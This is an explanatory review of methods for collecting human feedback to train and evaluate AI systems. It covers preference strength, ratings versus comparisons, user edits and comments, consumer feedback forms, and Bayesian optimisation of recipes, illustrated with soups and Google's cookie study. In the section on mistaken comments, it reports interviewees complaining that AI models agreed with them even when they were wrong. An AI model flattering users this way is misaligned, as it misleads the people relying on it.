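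The amounts look sensible. One labeller gave 6.34 to a full answer about common data structures when the alternative was only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". A pair of accurate explanations of the term "nuclear family" got 0.13. A plain comparison would have recorded one win for each pair. The labellers estimated, without measuring it, that giving an amount made each judgement about 6–10% slower.

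The amounts change how a reward model learns. For a request x with a worse response y, a better response y′ and a stated amount w, training minimises the squared error

( r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w )².

If a cook would pay $3 more for soup B than for soup A and the reward model puts B only 1 point ahead, the penalty is (1 − 3)², or 4. The penalty falls to 0 at a gap of 3 points and rises back to 4 at a gap of 5. The Bradley–Terry penalty instead keeps shrinking as the gap grows, so a single comparison doesn't determine how large the gap should be. Whitfill and Slocum also adapted Direct Preference Optimization to use the amounts and used that version in their experiments.

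This version predicted the stated amounts with 56% less squared error than ordinary Direct Preference Optimization on pairs held back from training. It had an advantage because only it had been trained on amounts. But training on random amounts wouldn't have helped, so people's answers must follow a pattern that a model can learn. That pattern isn't necessarily what a developer should care about. When several people labelled the same small set of items, they agreed only about 67% of the time.

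Putting labellers on a common scale also causes problems. Whitfill and Slocum divided each person's amounts by how much that person's answers varied. This cancels out a general habit of being generous with imaginary money, but it also removes real differences in how much people care. A vegetarian who would pay a lot to avoid bacon and a diner who barely minds could end up with the same numbers. This does little harm when the labellers stand in for one developer's preferences, as in Whitfill and Slocum's theory, but it matters when a system has to serve both people.

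Whitfill and Slocum tested whether the amounts lead to better models. In 401 trials, labellers judged two simplified models that differed on only three requests, then said which model they preferred overall. Training with amounts selected the preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for comparisons alone. The researchers had piloted several versions and expanded the one that looked promising, so the true advantage may be smaller. In a simulation with exact amounts, the trained model earned about 50% more reward.

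The most realistic test used the human data to train Mistral-7B, a small language model.

| Measure | Comparisons only | With stated amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, where the difference was substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, where the difference was style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

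As one would hope, training with amounts made the model somewhat less accurate on style and somewhat more accurate on substance. Whitfill and Slocum correctly describe the last row as almost 55% more wins, but both models lost more than nine times in ten. Both also favoured the preferred response little more than half the time. When the researchers changed how closely the model had to stay to its starting point, the advantage on the weighted measure ranged from about 4 to 28 points. It never reversed, but results that vary this much are probably noisy.

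Stated strength of preference is still worth collecting when it takes only a few seconds. If the amounts prove useless, the developer can discard them and keep the choices. For recipes, extra minutes of cooking might be a more natural unit than dollars. A cook could say they would spend 20 more minutes to make the better soup, and minutes, like dollars, have equal steps. Buttons marked "slightly better" and "much better" are quicker to use, but they don't show how many slight improvements are worth one large one.

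### Using ratings and comparisons together

Comparisons are good at putting similar outputs in order, and ratings can show whether any of them are good. Zhao and colleagues combined the two for the paintings. They first picked out anchors, which were paintings that the experts had rated almost identically and that covered different levels of the scale. They then ran the Elo system over all the comparisons. After each pass, they moved every anchor part of the way towards the position that its rating implied:

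new q = q + α(target − q),

where q is the painting's Elo score and α sets how strongly the rating pulls. Finally, an S-shaped curve converted the Elo scores into values between 1 and 5:

score = 1 + 4 / (1 + exp(−(aq + b))).

The researchers chose a and b to fit the anchors from all the categories, so a landscape's score is on the same scale as a figure painting's. Comparisons alone could not have done this, because nobody compared a landscape with a figure painting.

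To check the result, they repeated the procedure using Davidson's formula instead of Elo. The two sets of scores differed by an average of 0.16 points with the anchors and 0.28 without them. Some of that agreement is automatic because both methods used the same anchors, and the scale still reflects only what these experts mean by 1 to 5. For soups, the anchors could be a few recipes that everyone finds inedible and a few that everyone would serve to guests, and comparisons could place the rest.

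A developer who wants only the best few recipes from a large pool can save effort by changing formats along the way. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, propose a method that decides after every answer whether to ask for a thumbs up or down on one candidate or a comparison of two. It assumes that each candidate has one hidden quality θ, which governs both kinds of answer:

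P(thumbs up for A) = Φ(β₀(θ(A) − θ₀))

P(A chosen over B) = Φ(β₁(θ(A) − θ(B)))

Φ is an S-shaped curve much like the Bradley–Terry one, θ₀ is the level needed for a thumbs up, and the two β values set how accurate each kind of answer is. Because both formats depend on the same θ, an answer about one soup can change the estimate for another. If A has beaten B, a later thumbs up for B raises the estimate for A as well.

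The selection can be wrong by including a soup that doesn't belong among the best few or by leaving out one that does. At each turn, the method estimates the loss in quality from such mistakes and selects the question that should reduce it most per unit of budget. Near the end of the budget, it switches to the question most likely to improve the selection immediately.

Goldberger and Rudi tested this in simulations with 10 to 160 candidates, in which ratings were right 75% of the time and comparisons 85%. In a typical case with 40 candidates, the method used the first half of its budget mostly on ratings, first spread evenly and then focused on the promising candidates. In the second half, it switched to comparisons between candidates close to the cutoff. Using only ratings lost between 1.3 and 16 times as much quality as the method did, because ratings are poor at separating nearly equal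 candidates.

Using only comparisons did about as well as the mixture when a comparison took as much effort as two ratings. When it took as much effort as three, the loss rose by between 57% and 167% for comparisons alone and by between 43% and 88% for the mixture. Reading two recipes takes about twice as long as reading one, so comparisons alone may be good enough for recipes on a page. Ratings become more useful when comparing takes extra effort, such as scrolling back and forth between two long stories.

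A developer may not need the full algorithm. Spending half the budget on ratings and half on comparisons did worse than the adaptive method in 22 of 24 settings, but by at most 29%. All these figures come from simulated judges, so the best split could differ for real readers. The adaptive method suits selection better than training. It soon stops asking about weak candidates, so a reward model trained on its data would see few comparisons between bad soups and terrible ones and won't learn to tell them apart.

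### Matching the format to the task

None of these formats records why someone preferred an output, which is what written comments are for. The table is meant for outputs that people can judge by looking at or reading them.

| Purpose | Length of each output | Number of candidates | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| See which of two systems people prefer | Short, such as a poem or picture | Two per request | Pair with a tie button |
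| See which of two systems people prefer | Long, such as a detailed recipe or a story | Two per request | Pair with identical layouts and time to read both |
| Find out whether outputs are good enough | Any | One at a time | Rating, with an example of each level |
| Train a reward model when some improvements matter far more than others | Short or medium | Two per request | Pair plus stated strength |
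| Learn the order of a small set | Short | Four to nine | Full ranking |
| Find one good output quickly | Short | About four | Best of several |
| Collect many preferences quickly | Clear at a glance, such as a clip or picture | Dozens, up to about 200 | Two groups |
| Give a fixed collection meaningful scores | Short | Dozens | Comparisons for the order, with agreed ratings as anchors |
| Pick the best few from a large pool | Short or medium | Ten to 160 | Thumbs up or down first, then comparisons near the cutoff |

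## Collecting comments, edits and marks on parts of an output

Comments, edits and marks on part of a recipe can record a reason that a choice between two recipes leaves out, such as the soup being too salty. They are useful only if people make the effort to give them and a system can interpret them.

### Three features in one comment

Suppose ten yes-or-no features define a soup, such as whether it is vegan, whether it is low in salt and whether it needs a blender. That allows 2¹⁰, or 1,024, soups. A guest wants one of them, and the system starts with no information about which. It can show two soups that differ in one feature and ask which is closer to what the guest wants. Each correct choice halves the number of candidates, which is one bit of information, so ten choices identify the soup.

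If the guest instead writes "vegan, less salt, no blender", that settles three features at once and leaves 128 soups, so seven more choices are enough. The comment would rule out even more soups if the features it names were rarer. If only one soup in eight were vegan, the word "vegan" alone would rule out as many soups as three choices.

The example's main assumption is that the system interprets the comment correctly. "Vegan" rules out chicken stock and butter as well as meat. "Less salt" means less than in the soup the guest has just seen, so the system can't use the comment without that recipe. The guest also has to know what they want and be able to say it, which is easy when the comment is about a blender but hard when the soup tastes "flat". If the system misreads the comment, it throws out the right soup, and the guest can't recover it by choosing among the remaining 128. The ten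 choices are idealised too, since real people sometimes pick the wrong soup.

### From a comment to a record

Whatever form the feedback takes, the developer should store it with the request and the exact output the person saw. The developer can then use the same record to improve the next version for this user and to help train a model for everyone.

| Form | Example | Use for the current user | Use in training |
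|---|---|---|---|
| Free-text comment | "Too salty, and I don't own a blender" | Instructions for the next version; "no blender" can go into saved preferences | A list of faults, or the revised recipe paired with the original |
| Highlighted passage | "Simmer for 15 minutes", marked as bad | The system rewrites that step and keeps the rest | A pair of versions that differ only in that step |
| Direct edit | "15 minutes" changed to "45 minutes" | The user already has the corrected recipe; repeated edits reveal a habit | A text to imitate, a pair, and a measure of how much the user changed |
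| Slider for one attribute | Salt moved from 6 grams to 4 | A less salty version, and a starting point for next time | A pair labelled with the attribute and the size of the change |
| Follow-up request | "Can you make it vegan?" | A new version | A pair, if the request corrects a fault in the first answer |

Most of these training records are still pairs, but the two outputs differ in a known respect, so a reward model has a better chance of learning what made one of them better. The pair is reliable only if the user accepted the new version. A system asked to take out the salt may also take out the cumin, so the developer should also record whether the user kept the revision, changed it again or gave up.

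A slider marked in grams shows exactly how much less salt the cook wants, but not how much the extra salt bothers them. It also covers only attributes that a designer thought of in advance. A follow-up request needs no special interface, but it is harder to interpret. A cook who asks for a vegan version may be correcting a recipe that ignored the original request, or may have just remembered that a dinner guest is vegan.

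### What an edit teaches

People edit a recipe for their own use, so the developer gets the correction for free. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, show how one edit yields three training records. The model can learn to imitate the edited text, learn from a pair in which the edited text beats the original, or learn to avoid outputs that need a lot of editing, with the number of changed pieces of text as the penalty.

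Training a model to imitate the edited version goes wrong if the user fixed only the worst fault and left the others. Pairing the edited version with the original avoids this problem, because the edited version only has to be better than the original. The edit cost measures the amount of typing rather than the importance of the change, so changing "15 minutes" to "45 minutes" barely raises it, even if that change fixes the soup recipe. An unedited output gets a perfect score, even if the user disliked it so much that they closed the page.

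Misra and colleagues therefore trained a separate model on each kind of record, plus one on a combination, and let new users' edits decide among them. For each new request, their method picks the model with the lowest value of

C/N − α√(log t / N),

where C is the total edit cost of that model so far, N is how often the method has used it, t counts all the requests and α sets how strongly the method favours models it has rarely tried. This did better than relying on any one kind of record, although the users in the tests were simulated.

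A more serious problem arises when users add things that the model couldn't have known. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined 30,000 medical notes that an AI product had drafted from doctors' conversations with patients. It estimates that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one addition that the model's inputs didn't support. For example, a doctor may add a new test result, and a model trained to imitate the edited notes then learns to make up test results.

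Because the real notes are private, Jeong and colleagues tested the problem on summaries of hospital stays. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 simulated the edits, based on summaries that real clinicians had written. Three small models trained on the raw edits covered more of what clinicians would include but also invented more, and one model's accuracy rating fell from 3.39 to 1.94 out of 5. When the researchers undid the unsupported edits before training, the models kept much of the improvement in coverage with little or no loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten patients and, in nine cases, found those from the model trained on filtered edits at least as well supported as the original model's.

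The researchers also tried to remove edits that merely reflected one clinician's style, but this was much less reliable. Their automatic sorter agreed with the experts on only 13 of 25 edits, and the experts were unanimous on only 16. In recipes, corrections are probably no easier to distinguish from personal taste.

### Marks on parts of a text

Highlighting a passage takes less effort than editing it, because the person only has to point at the problem. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators read two long answers, marked the passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list and chose the better answer. On average, they marked 4.7 disliked passages per answer, but only one liked passage for every two answers. The model that wrote the answer then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from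 left to right. Each version and the next formed a training pair, so 277 answers produced 1,303 pairs.

Marking and choosing took 455 seconds per pair of answers, compared with 419 for choosing alone. People spent most of that time reading. When human judges compared answers from the trained models, the model trained on stepwise rewrites reached an Elo rating of 1634, against 1465 for the one trained on ordinary choices, so it would win about 73% of comparisons between the two. A model trained on only the original and the final rewrite reached 1612, so the intermediate steps made no clear difference.

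The annotators hardly ever marked the same passages. CH-Wang and colleagues reasonably point out that someone who leaves a passage unmarked may still agree with another person's complaint about it. A bigger gap in the evidence is that they didn't train a model on rewrites made without marks, so some of the benefit may have come from letting the model revise its answers, regardless of what the annotators said.

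Marks also suit pictures, where pointing is easier than describing. In September, OpenAI (2026) let ChatGPT users on phones open a generated image and add comments about what to change.

### Whether feedback helps a model fix its answer

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise flawed answers with and without a user's feedback, a comparison that CH-Wang and colleagues left out.

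For their synthetic data, they took a strong model's answers to 500 hard requests, such as programming, maths and logic problems, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash plant an error in each. It did this four times per answer, by swapping cause and effect, leaving out a crucial detail, replacing a name or number, or reversing the logic. In one example, it changed a command to delete inactive users into a command to delete all users. Gemini also wrote a short reply, like one a user might type, explaining how to fix the error. The natural data were 1,000 cases of real feedback from public chat collections.

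Gemini 3 Flash and a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, revised the answers. A stronger Gemini model checked whether each revision fixed the problem and, in a separate test, chose the better of the two revisions.

| Data and revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred revision without feedback | Judge preferred revision with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 37.8% | 27.2% |
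| Synthetic, Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 80.8% | 34.3% | 51.2% |
| Natural, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 55.4% | 32.5% |
| Natural, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 51.8% | 35.0% |

The remaining judgements were ties. Feedback raised the repair rate in all four rows, but in three of them the judge more often preferred the revision made without feedback. That preference could be fair when both revisions fixed the problem, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at the cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed it. For Gemini's revisions, the judge chose the repaired answer only 54.6% of the time on synthetic data and 34% on natural data.

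They attribute this to similar models missing the same errors. The judge saw the request and both revisions but not the feedback, so it had to notice the error by itself. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions, it chose correctly 87.7% of the time for errors it could fix without help and 72.2% of the time for errors it needed feedback to fix. Revisions made without feedback also changed tone and formatting more, and the judge seemed to favor that polish.

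The evidence is strong for the planted errors but weaker for the real conversations, where the automatic check of whether a revision had fixed the problem agreed poorly with a human's verdicts (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the synthetic data). Some of the judge's apparent mistakes there may not have been mistakes. The main synthetic results also leave out creative writing, because only 59% of the attempts to spoil a creative text clearly succeeded. The study therefore shows that comments help models correct errors, but it provides much less evidence about whether they help with taste. One practical lesson for developers is that the judge should be given the comment too, because without "I don't own a blender" it has no basis for preferring the recipe that avoids one.

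In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), Liu, Zhang and Choi had found such feedback noisy. Using the feedback to rewrite an answer was not necessarily better than having a strong model start again, and training on feedback improved results on an easier benchmark but not on a harder one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues offer a good explanation for the disappointing rewrites, but they didn't train any models, so the training results still stand.

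### Who answers and who stays silent

Users rarely give feedback. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite a dataset of about a million ChatGPT conversations, fewer than 4% of which contained feedback. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found that users of an in-house chat tool for programmers clicked thumbs up or down on only 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations.

*UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) sampled 40,000 sessions with a Chinese AI assistant and found only 65 clicks on the dislike button, but 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones. It counts repeated and rephrased requests as signs of dissatisfaction. That makes sense for a factual question, but someone who asks for a lentil soup recipe twice may simply want a second idea.

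The people who do answer are not typical. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses thumbs ratings of Anthropic's Claude, warns that users may be more likely to rate replies that were notably helpful or notably problematic. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) shows why more ratings of the same kind can't correct for this. If N people see a recipe, q is the share who like it, and r₊ and r₋ are the shares of satisfied and dissatisfied people who respond, then on average

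thumbs up = N × q × r₊

thumbs down = N × (1 − q) × r₋.

Counts of thumbs up and thumbs down don't show what share of readers liked an output unless the developer also knows how often satisfied and dissatisfied readers respond. Suppose 1,000 people see a recipe, and it gets 20 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down. If 4% of both groups responded, half of the readers liked it. If 2.5% of the satisfied readers and 10% of the dissatisfied ones responded, 80% liked it. If those two rates were reversed, only 20% liked it. To find out which is true, the developer could ask a random sample of readers and make sure nearly all of them answer.

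AI models are not yet good at judging satisfaction in place of users who leave no feedback. Hong and colleagues asked 26 models to tell from a conversation whether the user had been satisfied. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised 89% of the good replies but only 62% of the bad ones. A model trained on user feedback recognised fewer of the good replies (82%) but more of the bad ones (72%).

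### Vague and mistaken comments

Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people about why they don't explain what is wrong with an AI's output. Many found it easier to repeat the request, start a new chat or fix the text themselves. Some knew what they wanted but couldn't put it into words, and some inexperienced users didn't know they could give feedback.

The researchers then built FeedbackGPT, a version of the ChatGPT interface in which users can highlight passages, attach comments to them and open a side conversation where the model asks clarifying questions. Twenty people completed one writing task with it and one with ordinary ChatGPT. With FeedbackGPT, the share of feedback that specified what to change rose from 66% to 91%, and the share that referred to the goal of the task rose from 32% to 58%. One participant liked being able to mark the good parts so that the model would not change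 them.

Feedback did not become significantly clearer, though, and people still wrote things like "Need one more version". They typed more than twice as much per message, and nine of the 20 still felt the burden of giving the right feedback. They were no more satisfied with the finished text. Better tools can get more detail from people willing to make the effort, but that is a lot to ask for an everyday task like making soup.

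Even a vague comment helps somewhat when the output has a definite error. In the tests by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, the small model fixed 49% of the planted errors without feedback, about 60% when told only that something was wrong, 66% when told what the problem was and 81% when told how to fix it. "Something's off" is less useful when a soup has no error and just isn't to the cook's taste. The system should then ask one short question, such as whether the soup is too salty or too bland.

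It could also suggest likely changes for the user to tap. Kikuta (2026), in *Edit Recommendation*, used logs of real conversations to test whether models can predict the changes users will request. Some requests were inherently hard to predict. Hiding suggestions that were unlikely to be right raised the success rate of the rest by 12 to 25 percentage points.

A clear comment may still apply to only one person. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The comment helps this user, but a model shouldn't learn from it to make everyone's pasta vegan. They used a model to sort real feedback, and it classified only 47.9% of the cases as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. A human reviewer checked a sample of these classifications and agreed with 86% of them.

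Comments can also be wrong. If a cook says that green lentils need only fifteen minutes, a system that follows the comment will write a bad recipe. People in Sharma's interviews complained that AI models agreed with them even when they were mistaken. A sensible policy is to follow comments about taste, check comments about facts, and keep disputed claims out of the training data until other evidence supports them.

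### Feedback tools in consumer products

In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, a collaboration with the online marketplace eBay, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (October 2026) examined how 40 popular consumer products with AI features collect feedback. Eight had no way to give feedback, and many of the others used a barely adapted general satisfaction survey or bug report. Twenty-four eBay staff, including designers, engineers and lawyers, then assessed 12 of the tools in detail.

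Some buttons appeared only when the user hovered over the answer or held a finger on it. Labels such as "Being lazy" and "overactive refusal" made little sense to outsiders. Options for reporting bias or harm were often missing or hard to find. Most tools didn't explain who would see the feedback or what would happen to it, and some sent the vote before showing the privacy notice. When an answer combined text with recommended products, people disagreed about whether the thumbs referred to the text or the products.

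The researchers designed a prototype and tested it with 13 eBay users. Each watched a clip of an AI feature, imagined that something had gone wrong and tried to report it. Thumbs worked well for reporting unhelpful answers, but some people with a more serious problem looked for a separate way to report it. One participant said a five-star scale had "too many shades of gray". Most didn't realise they could tick several problems. The label "Do you have any other feedback?" led some to think the text box was only for problems missing from the list.

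Frik and colleagues recommend easy-to-see thumbs below the output, followed by an optional list of six to eight common problems, with "Other" at the end, and a large text box. The form should make clear that people can tick more than one problem. A thumb should count on its own. Users should see a thank-you message and an explanation of how the company will use their feedback. The researchers also recommend a separate way to report serious problems.

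These are sensible recommendations for making a form easy to understand. For a recipe site, the list might offer "too salty" and "took longer than stated", which are more useful to a developer than "inaccurate". We can't tell from the test whether these recommendations lead to more feedback or better training data, because the participants were paid to report imaginary problems. eBay funded the work and employs two of the four authors, although the outside researchers ran the user tests.

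### "Which response do you prefer?"

Chat products also interrupt people to ask for a choice. In one version of ChatGPT's prompt, users see two answers, a message that they are giving feedback on a new version of ChatGPT, and a warning that the answers may take a moment to load. They have to wait, read twice as much and make a decision they hadn't planned on. With two detailed recipes, that could take an extra minute. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*, one user complains about cramped columns that cut off the text and about losing momentum in the middle of a task. The user asks for a wider layout and a box for a short comment.

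In return, the company gets a choice from the person who wrote the request, rather than from an annotator who has to guess its purpose. It also gets the context of the choice. In AI Studio, for example, Google records the conversation history, uploaded files, model settings and which model wrote the response.

Companies describe how they use these choices only in general terms. Google says that the choices help it understand which outputs users find most helpful, that it uses feedback to improve its products and machine learning technologies, and that giving feedback is voluntary. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* warns that if users give feedback, the company may train on the entire conversation, even if they have opted out of training. It gives thumbs as an example of feedback but doesn't mention side-by-side choices. Neither company explains whether a particular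 vote trains a model or only helps decide which version to release. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that nobody outside the companies knows how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people and how much from AI.

The prompt reaches people who would never click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but the problem of who answers remains. *Give users an option to opt out of response selection* describes its author's habit of deleting the chat whenever the prompt appears. Others may click on either answer to get rid of the prompt, and their clicks look just like real preferences. A "skip" button would keep some of those clicks out of the data, and an optional comment box would let willing users give a reason.

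## Collecting feedback on outputs that must be cooked, built or played

Every outcome report on a soup recipe requires someone to cook a meal, so a developer who collects these reports will have dozens of judgements instead of thousands. Testing recipes picked at random would waste those judgements. Hiring tasters is also expensive. Thomas and colleagues put the price of a taste test at $2,100 for a 20-person university panel and $18,000 to $85,000 for an outsourced consumer test. Instruments can't yet replace the tasters.

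### Picking the next recipe to cook

Bayesian optimisation is a way of searching for the best version of something when every attempt is expensive. Engineers mostly use it to tune machine learning systems, but it suits any recipe that a developer can write as a short list of numbers, such as grams of lentils, minutes of simmering and teaspoons of cumin. It runs as a loop:

1. Set a lowest and a highest value for each number.
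2. Cook a few recipes scattered across those ranges and have people score them.
3. Fit a statistical model that predicts a score for every possible recipe, including those nobody has cooked, with a margin of error for each prediction.
4. Choose the recipe that looks most worth trying next.
5. Cook it, taste it, add the score to the data and go back to step 3 until the time or money runs out.

The model in step 3 is usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar recipes get similar scores. In a common version, the correlation between the scores of two soups that differ only in simmering time is

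exp(−d² / 2ℓ²),

where d is the difference in minutes and ℓ is a distance that the model estimates from the data. If ℓ is 10 minutes, the correlation is 0.61 for soups simmered 10 minutes apart and 0.14 for soups 20 minutes apart. Once people have tasted a 30-minute soup, the prediction for a 35-minute soup becomes much more certain, while the prediction for a 60-minute soup hardly changes.

Step 4 has to weigh a recipe with a good prediction against one with an uncertain prediction. A popular rule picks the recipe with the largest expected improvement over the best score so far:

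EI = (μ − b)Φ(z) + σφ(z), with z = (μ − b)/σ.

Here μ is the predicted score, σ is its margin of error (as a standard deviation) and b is the best score so far. φ is the height of the bell curve at z, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of z. Suppose the best soup so far scored 7. Recipe A has a predicted score of 7.2 and a σ of 0.2, while recipe B has a predicted score of 6.8 and a σ of 1. The expected improvement is 0.22 points for A and 0.31 for B, so the rule picks B, which will probably turn out worse than the current best but might be a lot better.

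IFT's *Can AI Predict Deliciousness?* describes a recent use of the method. The Food Intelligence Lab and the company Proxy Foods wanted to make a plant-based yogurt with a target creaminess, tanginess, consistency and uniformity. An AI agent picked seven ingredients, an optimiser proposed three recipes at a time, and a panel rated the results. After ten rounds, or 30 recipes, the yogurt was within 1% of the target. A food scientist given the same 40 hours got within 15%. The comparison covers only one product and one scientist, and Soham Patnaik, the engineer who presented the result, wants more trials before generalising. The percentages also measure how close each yogurt came to a preset target, not how much people enjoyed it.

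Researchers can do all the cooking at the start. In *Suggesting Cooking Recipes Through Simulation and Bayesian Optimization*, Garrido-Merchán and Albarca-Molina (2018) worked on a hot dog and a Caesar salad. They cooked 45 different meals, had experts score them, added artificial data based on what the cooks had learned, and trained a model to predict the scores. The optimiser then used the model's predictions in place of human scores. Its recipes scored higher than an expert's, but the scores came from the same model, and the researchers report errors of about 2.6 points on a ten-point scale. The experts approved of the suggested meals when they tested them afterwards. This method can produce a decent first version without a new meal for each trial, but errors of that size are too large for choosing between two good recipes.

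### Google's chocolate chip cookies

*Bayesian Optimization for a Better Dessert* (Kochanski, Golovin and colleagues, 2017) is the fullest account of the feedback loop with real food. The team used Google's optimiser, Vizier, to develop a chocolate chip cookie over 144 experiments. Each experiment involved baking one recipe, having people taste it and giving it a score. Ninety took place at Google's office in Pittsburgh and 54 at its headquarters in Mountain View, California.

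They started in Pittsburgh with six recipes that varied in salt, sugar, the share of brown sugar, vanilla, and the amount and type of chocolate. Later they also varied the butter, egg and baking soda, and added orange extract and then cayenne pepper. They baked about 20 cookies per recipe, usually 12 recipes at a time, and cut the cookies in half from the second day. About 31 colleagues, at least 80% of those who came, filled in a form at each tasting. Each taster ate about 13 half-cookies and rated about ten recipes.

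Each taster tried a control cookie first and rated the others against it. A score of 0 meant the cookie was as tasty as the control. The scale ran from −2 to 2 on the first day, but two tasters found this too coarse, so the team widened it to −3 to 3. The first control was a shop-bought Chips Ahoy. When the experimental cookies kept beating it, the team began baking a control alongside them.

A new scale or ingredient meant starting a new study, but Vizier could reuse the old data. It kept the earlier model as a first guess and trained a new layer to predict how the new scores differed from that guess, allowing for changes in scale and starting point.

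In California, the cookies were one of about four desserts at lunch. Three bakeries made about 1,000 cookies per recipe from dough refrigerated overnight. Serving a control was impractical, so willing diners rated the cookie on its own, using a tablet near the lunchroom exit. The scale ran from 1 ("Unpleasant. Don't do that again.") to 7 ("Nearly the best chocolate chip cookie I've ever had."). Recipes received a median of 55.8 ratings, and the best one averaged 5.4.

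The California test produced few ratings for the number of cookies baked. In Pittsburgh, 31 people rating ten of 12 recipes would have produced about 26 ratings per recipe from 20 cookies. The California test used about 50 times as many cookies to get about twice as many ratings, or 0.07 per cookie served. Kochanski and colleagues suspect that this rate was low because eating and scoring were separated. The tasters in Pittsburgh had also come to take part in an experiment, while the diners in California had come for lunch. Still, a developer would do well to ask people to rate a soup while they are at the table.

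Google's food service insisted on the right to veto or edit recipes before diners ate the cookies. When a chef edited a recipe, the team replaced the original suggestion in Vizier's database with the edited version, so each score was for the cookie people ate. The chefs made most of their edits early on and later came to trust even the unusual suggestions. Kochanski and colleagues call this editing essential to the California experiments, but keeping accurate records took effort, and a spreadsheet error set one of the limits on baking soda.

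The two sites ended up with different cookies. For each site, the table gives the recipe people rated highest and the one the final model predicted would be best.

| Per 167 g of flour | Pittsburgh, highest rated | Pittsburgh, predicted best | California, highest rated | California, predicted best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar | 108 g | 262 g | 127 g | 90 g |
| Butter | 129 g | 132 g | 81 g | 136 g |
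| Chocolate chips | 196 g dark | 186 g dark | 245 g milk | 259 g dark |
| Cayenne pepper | 1/4 tsp | 1/4 tsp | 1/8 tsp | Almost none |
| Orange extract | 3/8 tsp | 3/8 tsp | 0.12 tsp | 0.13 tsp |

Kochanski and colleagues summarise the difference as much less sugar in California and cayenne in Pittsburgh. This fits the predicted recipes, but not the highest-rated cookies. Both of those contained cayenne, and California's had slightly more sugar. California's predicted recipe had 90 grams of sugar, the least the search allowed, so a less sweet cookie might have scored higher. The researchers acknowledge that the overnight refrigeration or the setting, as well as local taste, could explain the differences. The Pittsburgh tasters also disagreed about the cayenne, which an average score doesn't show.

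To check that the search had made progress, the team calculated a z-score for each study:

z = (predicted score of the best recipe − average predicted score of random recipes) / combined standard deviation.

It came to 2.9, 0.91 and 1.6 for the three Pittsburgh studies and 1.8 for California. The best California recipe was predicted to score 1.8 standard deviations above a recipe picked at random from the allowed ranges. Beating a random recipe isn't very hard, and both scores are the model's own predictions. The result also depends on the ranges, because allowing half a teaspoon of cayenne makes some random cookies awful and the best one look better by comparison. The 0.91 comes from a study with only vanilla and orange as flavourings, where it was probably hard to bake a bad cookie, and the 2.9 is based on only six recipes.

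Kochanski and colleagues caution that the z-scores don't measure how efficiently Vizier searched, because nobody knows how good the best possible cookie is. The team also didn't give a pastry chef or a simpler method the same number of batches for comparison. The study is good evidence that a kitchen can use the loop to make cookies people like, but not that the loop is the quickest way to make them.

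### Rating against a fixed reference

When people rate each new cookie alongside the same control cookie, the rating becomes a comparison with a fixed reference. A humid afternoon or a hungry crowd will change how people feel about both cookies, but the difference between the two should stay much the same. Because the control marks zero on the scale, a developer can see whether every new recipe is worse than something people already know. The control also makes it possible to compare recipes that people tasted on different days, even if nobody tasted them together.

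However, someone has to cook the reference every time, and eating it leaves tasters with less appetite for the new recipes. The reference also becomes less useful when every new recipe beats it easily, as Google's team found with the Chips Ahoy.

*Improving Robotic Cooking using Batch Bayesian Optimization* (Junge, Hughes and George Thuruthel, 2020) describes an omelette-cooking robot built by engineers at Cambridge. Their colleague Iida explains in The Engineer's *Robot chef prepares and cooks acceptable omelettes* that people aren't very good at absolute judgements of taste and usually give relative ones. The team therefore switched to a batch algorithm, which proposes several omelettes at once so that tasters can compare them.

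### Production cost and evaluation cost

Methods for choosing which outputs to compare usually consider only the number of judgements. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues, 2025) separates the production cost of making a new candidate, in time, money or material, from the evaluation cost of comparing two candidates. A soup has to be cooked only once, however many comparisons it appears in. If the production cost is much lower than the evaluation cost, it makes sense to produce two new candidates for every comparison. If the costs are about equal, it is better to produce one and compare it with an existing candidate. If the production cost is much higher, each new candidate should be compared with all the earlier ones.

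Suppose a cook has 480 minutes, each soup takes 40 minutes to make and each comparison takes 5.

| Plan | Soups cooked | Comparisons | Minutes used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two new soups each time | 10 | 5 | 425 |
| Each new soup against the last one | 10 | 9 | 445 |
| Each new soup against all earlier ones | 8 | 28 | 460 |

Cooking two new soups and comparing them takes 85 minutes, so only five comparisons fit. Under the second plan, each soup after the first adds 45 minutes and one comparison. Under the third, n soups take 40n + 5n(n − 1)/2 minutes, which is 460 for eight soups and 540 for nine.

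The 28 comparisons overlap, like the pairs drawn from a ranking. Together they rank eight soups, which gives at most 15.3 bits of information, still more than the nine from the second plan or the five from the first.

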